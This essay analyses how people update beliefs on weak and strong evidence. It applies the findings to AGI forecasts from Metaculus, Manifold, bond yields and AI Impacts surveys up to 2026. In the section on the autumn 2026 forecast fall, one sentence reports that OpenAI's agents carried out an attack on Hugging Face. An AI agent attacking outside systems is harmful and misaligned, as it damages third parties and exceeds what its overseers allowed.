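Movement that is 20% too large on average could combine overreaction to some news with underreaction to other news. Psychologists had long found that people in laboratory experiments update too little, while economists found that share prices swing too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argued that both groups were right because people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, and the laboratory experiments had used only strong evidence.

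The experimenters tested this with 500 people and two decks of cards. The green deck had more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck had the reverse. Each participant saw one card from a deck chosen at random and estimated the chance that it came from each deck. If spades make up 55% of the green deck and diamonds make up 55% of the purple one, seeing a spade should raise the probability of the green deck from 50% to 55%. The experimenters could make the evidence weaker or stronger by changing the mix of cards.

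Almost everyone moved in the right direction. On average they moved too far when the correct answer was below 60% and not far enough when it was above two-thirds. Augenblick and colleagues put the crossover at 64%. They fitted a curve in which perceived strength equals 0.88 × *S*^0.76, where *S* is the true strength, measured as the logarithm of the odds. It implies these average answers:

| Correct probability after seeing the card | Average answer implied by the curve |
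|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% |
| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 83% |

In the top row, people change their estimates by almost twice as much as they should. The excess is less than one point, but it matters if weak news arrives every day.

Card decks are artificial, so the researchers also recruited 500 basketball fans and described an imaginary professional game to them. The fans estimated a team's chance of winning before and after events such as a basket. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence of who will win, while one near the end can decide the game. Compared with an independent statistical estimate, the fans overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, with the change coming in the third.

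Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern where people had money at stake. They studied bets on about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index, whose prices imply probabilities for where the index will end up. These probabilities moved more than uncertainty fell when the outcome was far off, but tended to move less than it fell when the outcome was near. For the options, the switch came about two weeks before expiry. This evidence is less direct than that from the card experiment, because the researchers could not observe how strong each piece of news was and used the time left instead. Option prices also reflect how much traders dislike risk, not just what they believe.

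The proposed explanation is that people usually know which way news points but not how strong it is. Someone who couldn't tell strong news from weak at all would treat every item as middling, and so would overreact to weak items and underreact to strong ones. Most people can partly tell the difference, but they know their estimate of strength is rough, so they still shift it towards the middle. The experiments support this explanation, because the pattern was stronger among people who gave more erratic answers, had less practice at the task, did worse on a test of careful reasoning or said they were unsure.

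The explanation assumes that people notice the news and know which way it points. When the direction is unclear, Augenblick and colleagues expect people to stay near their old belief and so underreact. People also give too little weight to the number of signals, as Augenblick and colleagues found when they showed participants several cards at once in another version of the experiment. So a person can overreact to each weak piece of news and still underreact to many of them together.

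### How a crowd can underreact when its members overreact

Bordalo and colleagues studied two long-running surveys of professional economic forecasters, each with about 40 participants at a time. The data run from 1968 to 2016 and cover 22 series of forecasts, each looking about a year ahead, for measures such as economic growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. For every series, they checked whether a revision to a forecast predicted the revised forecast's error.

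The average forecast underreacted to news in 17 of the 22 series, while individual forecasters overreacted in 14. For the total value of US output, when the average forecast rose by one percentage point, the outcome was typically 0.56 points above the new forecast. But when an individual forecaster raised their forecast by one point, they typically overshot by 0.22 points.

An example with invented numbers shows how overreaction and underreaction can happen at once. Suppose each forecaster relies on a private indicator of growth, such as orders at companies they know.

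1. The indicators are noisy. When one reads three points above expectations, growth turns out only one point above expectations on average.
2. A sound forecaster who sees that reading would raise their forecast by one point. These forecasters raise theirs by 1.5 points, so over many quarters their revisions prove too large. Individually, they overreact.
3. Now suppose growth really is going to be three points above expectations. Some indicators read too high and others too low, but across many forecasters the noise cancels and the readings average three points above.
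4. Each forecaster moves half as far as their own indicator, so the average forecast rises by 1.5 points. Anyone who could see all the indicators would have raised it by three.

The average has moved half as far as the group's combined evidence warrants, because no forecaster uses the others' evidence. A median would move the same distance if the readings were scattered evenly around the truth.

So a crowd's median forecast can underreact to news even when its members don't. If those members all reacted more strongly, the median would improve but their own forecasts would get worse. An analyst who knows that the median underreacts could instead enlarge its revisions afterwards.

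All of this depends on the evidence being private. If everyone sees the same noisy indicator come in three points above expectations, they all raise their forecasts by 1.5 points when one point is warranted, so the average overreacts as much as each forecaster does. In Bordalo and colleagues' model, the average becomes less sluggish as more of the information is public, and can even overreact. Their results for five-year and ten-year government bond yields fit this. Forecasters get much of the same information about yields from market prices, and their average forecast showed almost no sluggishness. In a later review, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer concluded that individuals' beliefs, and sometimes the consensus, are too optimistic in good times and too pessimistic in bad ones.

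The pattern has exceptions. Individual forecasters underreacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates, and the model does not explain why. A wish to stand out might make some forecasters exaggerate, but it can't fully explain the overreaction, because individuals also overreacted in the survey that kept them anonymous. According to the model, they reacted about 50% more strongly to news than they should have.

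### Are people who take small steps more accurate?

Data from the Good Judgment Project, which Augenblick and Rabin studied, also show which updating habits are associated with accuracy. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) followed 515 of the project's forecasters, who worked alone, across 481 questions between 2011 and 2015. Half of the questions closed within 81 days. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points when updating.

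The researchers measured each person's updating habits on half of their questions and accuracy on the other half, so that the same forecasts weren't used for both. They scored accuracy with the Brier score, a squared error that here runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. They then split the forecasters at the median twice, once by how often they updated and once by how far they moved their forecasts.

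| Updating habit | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small steps, frequent | 0.292 |
| Large steps, frequent | 0.374 |
| Small steps, infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large steps, infrequent | 0.432 |

Forecasters who made small, frequent updates had errors about a third lower than those who made large, infrequent ones. The dividing line between small and large was 19 points, and even superforecasters, who made about five forecasts per question, moved by 11 points on average. Forecasters who often re-entered the same number, however, were slightly less accurate than others.

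People who updated in small steps were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no better than anyone else but improved as they took in new information. A forecaster's past accuracy was still more informative than either habit. Once the researchers accounted for it, the link between step size and accuracy shrank by about three-quarters.

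None of this shows that smaller steps make anyone more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues tested this by recalculating everyone's forecasts with smaller or larger steps. Shrinking every step by 30% made the final forecasts about 4% worse, while enlarging the steps by 20–30% made them 0.3% better. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger steps and 25% with smaller ones.

The project included an experiment in which the organisers gave about half of the participants, chosen at random, an hour of training. The training improved accuracy by 8–10%, and trained forecasters also took steps that were 12% smaller. The researchers estimated that smaller steps accounted for 29% of the benefit, with a plausible range of 9% to 55%, and wrote in Scientific American that updating techniques can be taught. But the organisers randomised only the training, not the step size, so smaller steps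 could be a by-product of better forecasting. The training taught people to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened) and to combine several sources, which would improve their first forecasts and leave them with less to correct.

Most of these people would have gained from larger steps, yet Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasters in the same project moved too much. Atanasov and colleagues also ran a version of the movement test and found too much movement, mostly among people who took large steps. Bad first forecasts could explain both the excess movement and the gain from larger steps. Suppose someone carelessly says 10% when the evidence supports 50%, then reads more and moves to 50%. That step adds 0.16 to their movement, well over the budget of 0.09 for a forecast that starts at 10%, so they fail the movement test. But the correction was right, and a smaller one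 would have left them less accurate. Some of the 20% excess may therefore come from people correcting poor first guesses rather than overreacting to news.

### What should carry over to AI dates?

The finding about weak and strong evidence seems the most likely to carry over to AI forecasts, since it held for card decks, basketball and financial markets. In the card experiment, the crossover of 64% corresponds to evidence that is about 1.8 times (64/36) as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. A single benchmark result or model release will usually be weaker evidence than that. AI companies would release better models every few months whether AGI was five years away or 25, so one more release is weak evidence for either date.

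Suppose a release is 1.1 times as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 as if it doesn't. A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI by then at 40% should move to 42.3%, but the curve from the card experiment predicts a move to 43.6%. After ten such releases, the forecaster should be at 63%, but would be at 74% if they made the same mistake each time.

A sustained change of trend is stronger evidence. If it is ten times as likely when AGI is coming by 2030, the forecaster should go from 40% to 87%, but the curve predicts they will reach only 78%. A change of trend appears as a series of separate measurements, and people give too little weight to how many measurements agree. I therefore expect forecasters to overreact to individual releases and be slow to accept that the pace of progress has changed. Some AI news could also point either way. A company that delays a model may have run into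 technical trouble or may have built something too capable to release safely. If Augenblick and colleagues are right, people will tend to underreact to news like that.

It is harder to say how a crowd's median AGI date will respond to news. METR's time horizons and new model releases are public, so thousands of forecasters may overreact to them together and move the median too far. Fewer forecasters have access to evidence such as what engineers see inside an AI company, so the median is likely to reflect it slowly. We can't tell from the economic surveys which effect is larger for AGI, and a crowd could overreact to a launch while underreacting to slower changes that only some of its members have noticed.

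The findings about skill are the least safe to apply to AGI forecasts. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project could see their scores throughout each season, and half of their questions closed within three months. No AGI date has resolved, so people who forecast AGI can revise for years without learning whether their revisions helped. Practice reduced errors in the card experiment, but it may not do so when forecasters can't see how their forecasts turned out.

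Atanasov and colleagues suggest that updating habits could help identify good forecasters when outcomes are far off, such as for disruptive technologies. That would be very useful for AGI, but small updates were a sign of skill in the tournament because the best forecasters had started close to the right answer. Someone who settled on 2060 for bad reasons and rarely budges will also make small updates. The researchers also warn that their results may not hold where large, sudden shifts are common, and AI may be such a field.

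## How have crowd and market forecasts moved?

The AGI dates on Metaculus moved decades earlier in 2022 and 2023, later during 2025, and earlier again in the autumn of 2026. Several of these moves don't fit the news that people usually connect with them. From November 2025 to July 2026, the date for "weakly general AI" stayed about two years away. The passage of time alone should have moved the date even later, so this pattern is less suspicious than it looks.

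### The dates since 2020

Metaculus updates its forecasts continuously, so the table uses copies saved on particular days. Most are Metaculus pages, and the rest come from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* and two similar pages on that site. The figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder, an AI news site, and from Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), which reposted the opening of The Decoder's article. The dates in brackets mark the middle half of the distribution.

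| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | Not yet open | Lifeboat Foundation |
| Jul 2022 | | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| Jul 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 | The Decoder |
| Undated, probably 2024 | 21 Oct 2027 (Dec 2025–Mar 2032) | 31 Jul 2032 | Metaculus |
| 22 Feb 2025 | | 4 Apr 2030 (Oct 2026–Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| 18 Jul 2025 | 2 May 2027 (Dec 2025–May 2030) | | Metaculus |
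| 9 Aug 2025 | | Jul 2032 (Nov 2027–Dec 2041) | Metaculus |
| 31 Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 (Jan 2026–Jun 2030) | | Metaculus |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028–Jun 2045) | Metaculus |
| 26 Feb 2026 | | Apr 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 Mar 2026 | | Sep 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 Mar 2026 | 11 Apr 2028 | Aug 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 Jun 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (Nov 2026–Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029–Jun 2041) | Metaculus |
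| 26 Jul 2026 | 23 Aug 2028 | Oct 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 Oct 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (Sep 2026–Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (Mar 2028–Oct 2036) | Metaculus |

### The fall of 2022 and 2023

The crowd's AGI dates drifted later through 2021, then turned sharply earlier around the start of 2022, almost a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The fall is usually attributed to the shock of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. The general AI date did move from mid-2057 to October 2031 in the year that included both releases.

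The AI models announced in spring 2022 are better candidates. Between March and May, Google and DeepMind published the language models PaLM and Chinchilla, and Gato, a single network that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2. But some people discussing the chart online place the turn in December 2021, before any of these. One of them suggested that the cause was chain-of-thought prompting (having a model write out its reasoning), which was starting to attract attention. Others answered that the data are too noisy to identify a month, because some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made in late 2021.

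Readers also disagreed about the shape of the fall. One saw a long slide through 2022 and 2023, and another saw a single steep drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat line. In a straight line fitted to the forecasts from 2022 onwards, the date moved 16 years closer every year, which would have put AGI's arrival on 31 October 2023. No formal test of the full history seems to have been published. The straight-line fit shows the danger of an informal one, because the trend in a forecast measures how people have changed their minds, and extending it does not predict when AGI will arrive.

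A 26-year fall in a median date can also reflect a moderate change of belief. Suppose the cumulative probability on the July 2022 curve for general AI rose by one percentage point a year between 2031 and 2057. Under that assumption, the crowd gave AGI about a 24% chance of arriving by October 2031, and a year later it gave 50%. That 26-point revision is large, but as a single step it has a belief movement of only 0.07, against a lifetime budget of 0.18 for a forecast that starts at 24%.

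Later forecasts have neither reversed much of the fall nor continued it. Every later median for general AI in the table lies between April 2030 and June 2033, within two years of the July 2023 figure. A large reversal would suggest that the crowd had overreacted, and a continued fall would suggest that it had reacted too slowly. On this evidence the revision looks about right, but it is only one revision, and a later forecast can't reveal a mistake that the crowd is still making.

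The forecast for the weak question did partly reverse. In July 2023, its median was January 2026. The median was even earlier, 18 October 2025, when Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened. By about 2024, it had moved to the autumn of 2027. Without dated copies of the forecast from those months, we can't tell how much of the shift came from time passing and how much from people deciding they had been too excited.

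### Moves in 2025 that don't fit the news

In February 2025 the median forecast for general AI was April 2030, over two years earlier than in the undated copy. The earlier date fits the news, since in December 2024 OpenAI had announced o3, a reasoning model with striking scores on difficult mathematics and puzzle tests.

By 9 August the median had moved 27 months later, to July 2032. Over the same period, METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every seven months, the AI 2027 scenario drew wide attention, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is hard to see why this news would lead forecasters to expect AGI later.

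A change in who was forecasting could plausibly explain the shift. The question had 1,499 forecasters in February and 1,741 in August, so 242 people joined in under six months. Under Metaculus' weighting, the newest 242 forecasts carry about 95% of the weight. Not all of those came from newcomers, because existing forecasters were updating too. Still, if the newcomers were more sceptical, they could have produced much of the shift without anyone changing their mind. Testing this would require each forecaster's prediction history.

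Another popular explanation for the later dates of 2025 is GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August and many people found disappointing. Scepticism that spread during September and October, for whatever reason, fits the timing better. The general AI date had already reached July 2032 two days after the release. The weak question's median moved 13 days *earlier* between the copies from 18 July and 31 August, and by 30 October it had moved six months in the other direction. If GPT-5 was responsible, most of the reaction took more than three weeks to appear.

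The general AI median made a smaller jump in early 2026, moving seven months earlier between 26 February and 15 March, from April 2033 to September 2032. Both Longterm Wiki copies show 650 comments, so anyone who changed their forecast because of a new argument didn't discuss it on the page. By 20 June the median had moved later again, to February 2033. A few dozen forecasts could have been enough to cause both moves.

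### A date that stayed two years away

The weak question provides a good example of a receding date.

| Date of copy | Median | Days away |
|---|---|---|
| 18 Jul 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 653 |
| 31 Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 | 596 |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | 717 |
| 4 Nov 2025 | 10 Nov 2027 | 736 |
| 20 Mar 2026 | 11 Apr 2028 | 753 |
| 20 Jun 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 | 734 |
| 26 Jul 2026 | 23 Aug 2028 | 759 |

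In the 264 days from 4 November to 26 July, the median forecast moved 287 days later, or about 1.09 days per day. The rate is 1.16 days per day if we start on 30 October instead, because the median moved 24 days later in the five days before 4 November.

The simplest explanation is that weakly general AI didn't arrive. That wasn't surprising, because a forecaster who assumed the same chance of arrival each day, with a median always 750 days away, would have given a 78% chance that it wouldn't arrive between November and July.

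The crowd's curve was more lopsided than that forecaster's, so its median should have receded even faster. On 31 August 2025 Metaculus showed a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Straight lines between those points put about 36% of the probability before 26 July 2026. Someone who held this forecast and had seen no arrival by that date, but learned nothing else, would have to drop those 36 points. Their new median would be the date that splits the remaining 64 points in half, which is where the old curve reaches 68%, in mid-2029. A smooth curve would put it a few months earlier. The crowd's actual median was August 2028, so it receded less than the passage of time alone required.

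Either there was some encouraging news over those 11 months, or many forecasters hadn't removed the dates that had passed.

If nobody had updated their forecasts after November, the median would have stayed at 10 November 2027 and come one day closer every day. So inattention can't make a date recede, though it can explain why this one didn't recede further.

One trader on Manifold bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because the strict criteria included the *Montezuma's Revenge* test and required a single unified system. As more powerful models come out and nobody runs the tests, forecasters may decide that the delay in meeting the criteria has little to do with capability.

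The other question gives this explanation some support. Between 30 October 2025 and 26 July 2026, the weak date moved ten months later while the general AI date moved eight months earlier. News that AI progress was slowing should have pushed both dates later. A delay specific to the weak question would move only the weak date. Time passing without an arrival would also move mainly the weak date, because forecasters had put far more probability on the months that had just passed for the weak question than for the general one.

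The weak question had 1,674 forecasters in August 2025 and about 1,800 by July 2026. If Metaculus rounds to the nearest hundred, at least 76 people joined. The newest forecasts get the most weight, so these newcomers could easily have moved the median by several months in either direction.

The passage of time is enough to explain why the date moved later, but the other three explanations may also have played a part. The change in belief was modest. By the same straight-line method, the chance of weakly general AI by the end of 2028 fell from 64% in August 2025 to 54% in June 2026, while the median date slipped by 14 months.

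### The fall in the autumn of 2026

The forecast dates had been getting later, but they moved earlier in the three months to 26 October 2026. The weak median moved almost a year earlier, to September 2027, and the general AI median nearly two years earlier, to November 2030.

METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic can't explain this, because METR released it on 5 November, according to Mother Jones. The attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, doesn't explain it well either. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack in mid-July and the news broke that month, but the weak median was still in August 2028 on 26 July.

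Events in September are stronger candidates for what moved the forecasts. *Is This the Singularity?* reports that OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On the same day, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned over the risks that both companies were taking. We can't tell from two copies three months apart which of these events mattered, or whether forecasters reacted to their combined effect. Forecasters were paying more attention, though. The weak question gained 65 comments between 20 June and 26 October, compared with 25 in the three months before.

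The October copy of the weak forecast puts a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, which was already more than a month past when the copy was made. Old forecasts that nobody had updated must account for some of this. But Metaculus weights recent forecasts so heavily that all except the newest 115 or so share only about a quarter of the total weight. Even if every one of those older forecasts had put all its probability in the past, together they would barely account for the probability before 23 September.

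Some recent forecasters may therefore have put probability on past dates deliberately. The original rules allow this because, if judges later decide a system met the criteria, the official date is the day its developers first described it in public. So a forecaster can reasonably believe that weakly general AI already exists but nobody has confirmed it yet.

Someone who is sure that no existing system qualifies for the weak question should discard the roughly 27% of its probability that lay before 26 October. The median of the remaining probability is around November 2028, 14 months later than the published median. So part of the weak question's move to earlier dates may reflect new opinions about systems that had already been announced. The general AI question doesn't have this problem, since its lower quartile was still in 2028, and its median moved earlier by even more.

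Forecasters also came to expect faster progress after weak AGI. The crowd's median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 42 months in the undated copy, 33 months in October 2025 and 28 months in October 2026. Because this forecast is a length of time rather than a date, it doesn't get pushed back when a year passes without AGI. But only about 350 people had answered the question.

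The crowd was much less worried about human extinction than about being surprised by AGI. In October 2026, 168 forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. This estimate deserves little trust, because forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

### Testing the general AI forecast

Five dated copies of the general AI forecast include quartiles. Five is enough to try the tests for overreaction and underreaction, but far too few to draw a conclusion. For each copy, I estimated the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 by interpolating linearly between the quartiles. To allow for the passage of time, I spread the first 25% of the probability evenly between the copy's date and its lower quartile.

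| Date of copy | Chance by the end of 2030 | Expected from the previous copy if nothing but time had passed | Revision due to news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Feb 2025 | 52% | | |
| 9 Aug 2025 | 42% | 49% | −7 points |
| 30 Oct 2025 | 37% | 40% | −3 points |
| 20 Jun 2026 | 36% | 33% | +3 points |
| 26 Oct 2026 | 51% | 34% | +16 points |

Over 20 months, the crowd's probability fell by 16 points and then returned almost exactly to where it began. The largest revision came in the autumn of 2026.

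The four revisions have a total movement of 0.034. Uncertainty rose by 0.020 over the same revisions (a reduction of −0.020), so movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by about 0.05. An excess suggests overreaction, but this one is only about one standard error from zero, and the total movement is about 1% of the amount that Augenblick and Rabin recommend for a test. Nearly all of the excess comes from the last revision, without which it would be 0.002.

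The regression of each revision on the previous one uses only three pairs of revisions. Its slope of about 2 would suggest extreme underreaction, with each revision followed by one about twice as large in the same direction, but a probability can't keep moving like that without passing 0 or 1. The copies are also unevenly spaced, from less than three months apart to nearly eight, and people joined throughout.

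The two tests point in opposite directions, and neither is strong evidence. These data can't show whether the crowd overreacts or underreacts, or whether its members behave differently from its median. They do show that news has moved the forecast both earlier and later, so the crowd doesn't simply predict an earlier date every year or automatically push the date back.

Even the complete record would leave a lot of doubt about whether the forecasts react soundly to news. Metaculus opened the general AI question in August 2020, so by October 2026 there were about 74 monthly revisions. With that many, a correlation between successive revisions has to exceed roughly 0.23 to stand out from chance, and many realistic biases would produce a smaller one.

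### Prediction markets

Manifold, whose traders bet play money, has markets on whether AGI will arrive before a fixed date. These avoid the problems with medians. The price in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* was 14% on 4 November 2025 and 15% on 9 May 2026. Between those dates, Metaculus' weak date moved back by about six months, which on its own would suggest that forecasters were losing confidence. Manifold's traders were not, because their price rose by a point when six months without AGI should have lowered it by a point or two if their view of progress hadn't changed.

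The price in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* fell from 5% on 22 February 2026 to 3% on 9 May. Most of that drop can be explained by the shorter time left, since a 5% chance spread evenly over the rest of the year would have shrunk to about 3.8% by 9 May.

Both markets define AGI loosely, as a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. About 300 people had traded in each, far fewer than the number who made forecasts on Metaculus. One-point changes in such markets mean little. The copies end well before autumn 2026, when comparing the markets with Metaculus would be most informative.

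A market can also look stable because hardly anyone uses it. The expected date in Manifold's copy of the general AI question moved four months later in a year, from 2036.04 in April 2025 to 2036.38. Between February 2025 and March 2026, the Metaculus median for the same event moved 28 months later. Manifold reports a mean rather than a median, but the main reason for the difference is probably that there was almost no trading on its market. It had 23 traders at both times, and the total amount traded stayed at about 12,000 units of play money.

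In March 2025 the Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of that year stood at 29%. In July the Metaculus forecast was 25% by 28 December. The two crowds weren't independent, because the market's description quoted the Metaculus date and linked to it. The market also relied on "industry experts" to agree that weak AGI had arrived, and one would-be trader stayed out because such experts might be biased. Its price therefore depended partly on who traders expected the judges to be.

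Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest real-money prediction markets, have offered contracts on whether OpenAI will *announce* that it has achieved AGI. The price isn't a clean forecast of capability, because a company might announce early to attract investors or avoid announcing for legal reasons. Goodheart Labs combines Kalshi's prices with forecasts from Manifold and Metaculus, and its median in May 2026 was 2031. Because that figure includes Metaculus' forecasts, it isn't independent support for Metaculus' date.

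### Bond yields when new models come out

Investors have far more money at stake in the bond market than anyone has on a forecasting site, and long-term bonds should be sensitive to transformative AI. In a standard economic model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

*r* = *δ* + *γg* + *m* − ½*γ*²*v*.

Here *δ* is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *v* is the uncertainty about growth, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

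If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates. With *γ* at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 5% raises the rate by three percentage points. People also have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill them, and a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds one point. Only greater uncertainty about future wealth lowers rates, because it leads people to save more.

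In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined how yields on US government bonds, both ordinary and inflation-protected, and corporate bonds moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. The movements were large and statistically significant, mainly for long-term bonds. On average, yields fell and stayed lower for weeks.

Under the model, this means investors came to expect less growth, or saw extreme outcomes such as extinction or limitless abundance as less likely, or both. Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in uncertainty about growth did not appear to explain the result. The fall in inflation-protected yields also suggests investors weren't simply expecting AI to make goods cheaper.

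Bond yields can fall after an AI model's release even if investors still think transformative AI is likely, because prices respond to the difference between the release and what investors expected. A very good model could lower yields if they had expected an even better one. But if their expectations were sound, good and bad surprises should roughly balance over many releases. An average fall in yields therefore means either that the models kept disappointing investors or that the sample was too small for the surprises to even out.

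Other explanations don't involve the date of AGI. Yields also respond to inflation figures and central bank decisions, which moved bond markets strongly in 2023 and 2024, and a window of several weeks will usually include some of that news. The economic model also treats the economy as a single average person. If a new AI model made workers fear for their jobs, they might save more even as they expected faster growth, and their savings would push yields down. The owners of AI companies might become richer but would probably save much of the gain.

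The bond study has one advantage over the Metaculus history because its events were chosen before any reaction was measured. Someone with access to Metaculus's daily record could do the same by listing the major releases, choosing a window of a few weeks around each, and measuring how much the probability of AGI by a fixed date changed in each window.

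## Have surveyed experts changed their minds, or do the surveys measure their wording?

Surveyed AI researchers have probably changed their minds. Between 2016 and the end of 2024, their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 to 2042, and most of that shift came in little more than a year. But rewording a question can move the answer by more than that, and survey teams have rarely asked the same people the same question twice. A difference of a few years between two surveys is therefore weak evidence that anyone reacted to news.

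### Four surveys in eight years

AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI venues the same question four times: when will unaided machines be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers? It also asks about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not companies adopt it. The table shows when the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%.

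| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Years away | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| Dec 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the dates from surveys up to 2023, and Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports those from the latest survey.

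In 2023, AI Impacts offered $50 each to the people it reached by email, and 15% replied. In 2024 it sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, or 10%, including some from people it had invited by mistake and later removed. Grace and colleagues checked whether people with unusual views were more likely to reply in 2023, and found nothing that would change the results much. The 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

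AI Impacts published the latest answers in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them. The survey series' most recent forecast is now 2042 instead of 2047, but the answers were collected too early to show how researchers reacted to events in 2025 or 2026.

The distance in the fourth column fell from 45 years to 18. Under Platt's law, it would have stayed at about 30 years.

The median date for HLMI hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) first gave the 2022 median as 2059, and small changes to the code and data cleaning later made it 2060, a change as large as the one between the two surveys. But a stable date doesn't quite mean an unchanged opinion. A forecaster who gives HLMI the same chance of arriving every year, and whose median was 2061 in 2016, would have said 2067 by 2022.

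### From 2060 to 2047 in fourteen months

The 13-year shift happened between the 2022 and October 2023 surveys. In those fourteen months, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google launched Bard, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, and Anthropic released the first two versions of Claude. Thousands of people signed two public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union began to discuss regulation. Any of these could have influenced the respondents, and we can't tell from two surveys how much of the shift came from better AI and how much from hearing colleagues worry about it.

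The surveyed experts' forecast shifted moderately when measured in probability. The 2022 curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, so a straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047. A year later, the figure for 2047 was 50%, about 17 points higher. Over roughly the same period, the Metaculus crowd's date for general AI moved twice as many years as the experts' 50% date, and its probability rose by an estimated 26 points.

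In both surveys, respondents also dated 32 narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. These dates moved only 1.0 year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If researchers had concluded that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought, we might expect these dates to have moved more. Comparing this with the 13-year shift in the HLMI date overstates the contrast, because respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, which left little room for the dates to move earlier. But the contrast still suggests that people don't work out their HLMI date by adding up the tasks that remain.

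AI Impacts also widened its sample, inviting authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023. In *FAQ*, Grace lists this and a few added questions as the biggest differences between the surveys. The wider sample probably doesn't explain the shift, because the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held very similar views to everyone else.

### Differences that come from the question

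AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of two question formats. Half are given fixed years and state a probability for each, such as the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years. The other half are given fixed probabilities and state a year for each, such as when the chance will reach 50%. Someone with a settled forecast would give consistent answers in either format. In 2023, the median forecast was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. AI Impacts weights the two formats equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

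Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the answers even more. Respondents in 2023 put full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years after HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The average respondent to the HLMI question, which asks about tasks, gave a 50% chance by 2047, when the curve for occupations was still below 20%.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. They suggest several possible reasons:

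- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- People who answered about occupations first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made the whole project seem harder. (The most common suggestions were computing and mathematical jobs, which are close to the respondents' own.)
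- "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does.
- Some people may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

Most reports quote only the earlier date. AI Impacts admitted in 2022 that its headline figure "biasedly" left out the occupation answers. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski combined the two sets of 2023 answers and got a median of 2073. He also fitted more flexible curves and used the median respondent instead of the average, so the change doesn't come from the occupation answers alone.

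| Comparison | Gap between the medians |
|---|---|
| HLMI in the 2023 and 2024 surveys | 5 years |
| Respondents with a first degree from Asia and all others, 2023 | 11 years |
| HLMI in the 2022 and 2023 surveys | 13 years |
| Fixed years and fixed probabilities, 2023 | 17 years |
| The headline HLMI date and Adamczewski's combined date, 2023 | 26 years |
| Every task and every occupation, 2023 | 69 years |

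These gaps make the dates hard to trust. They distort the change between surveys less, because AI Impacts used the same wording and mix of formats each time. If a format adds ten years to the date in both surveys, subtracting one date from the other removes them.

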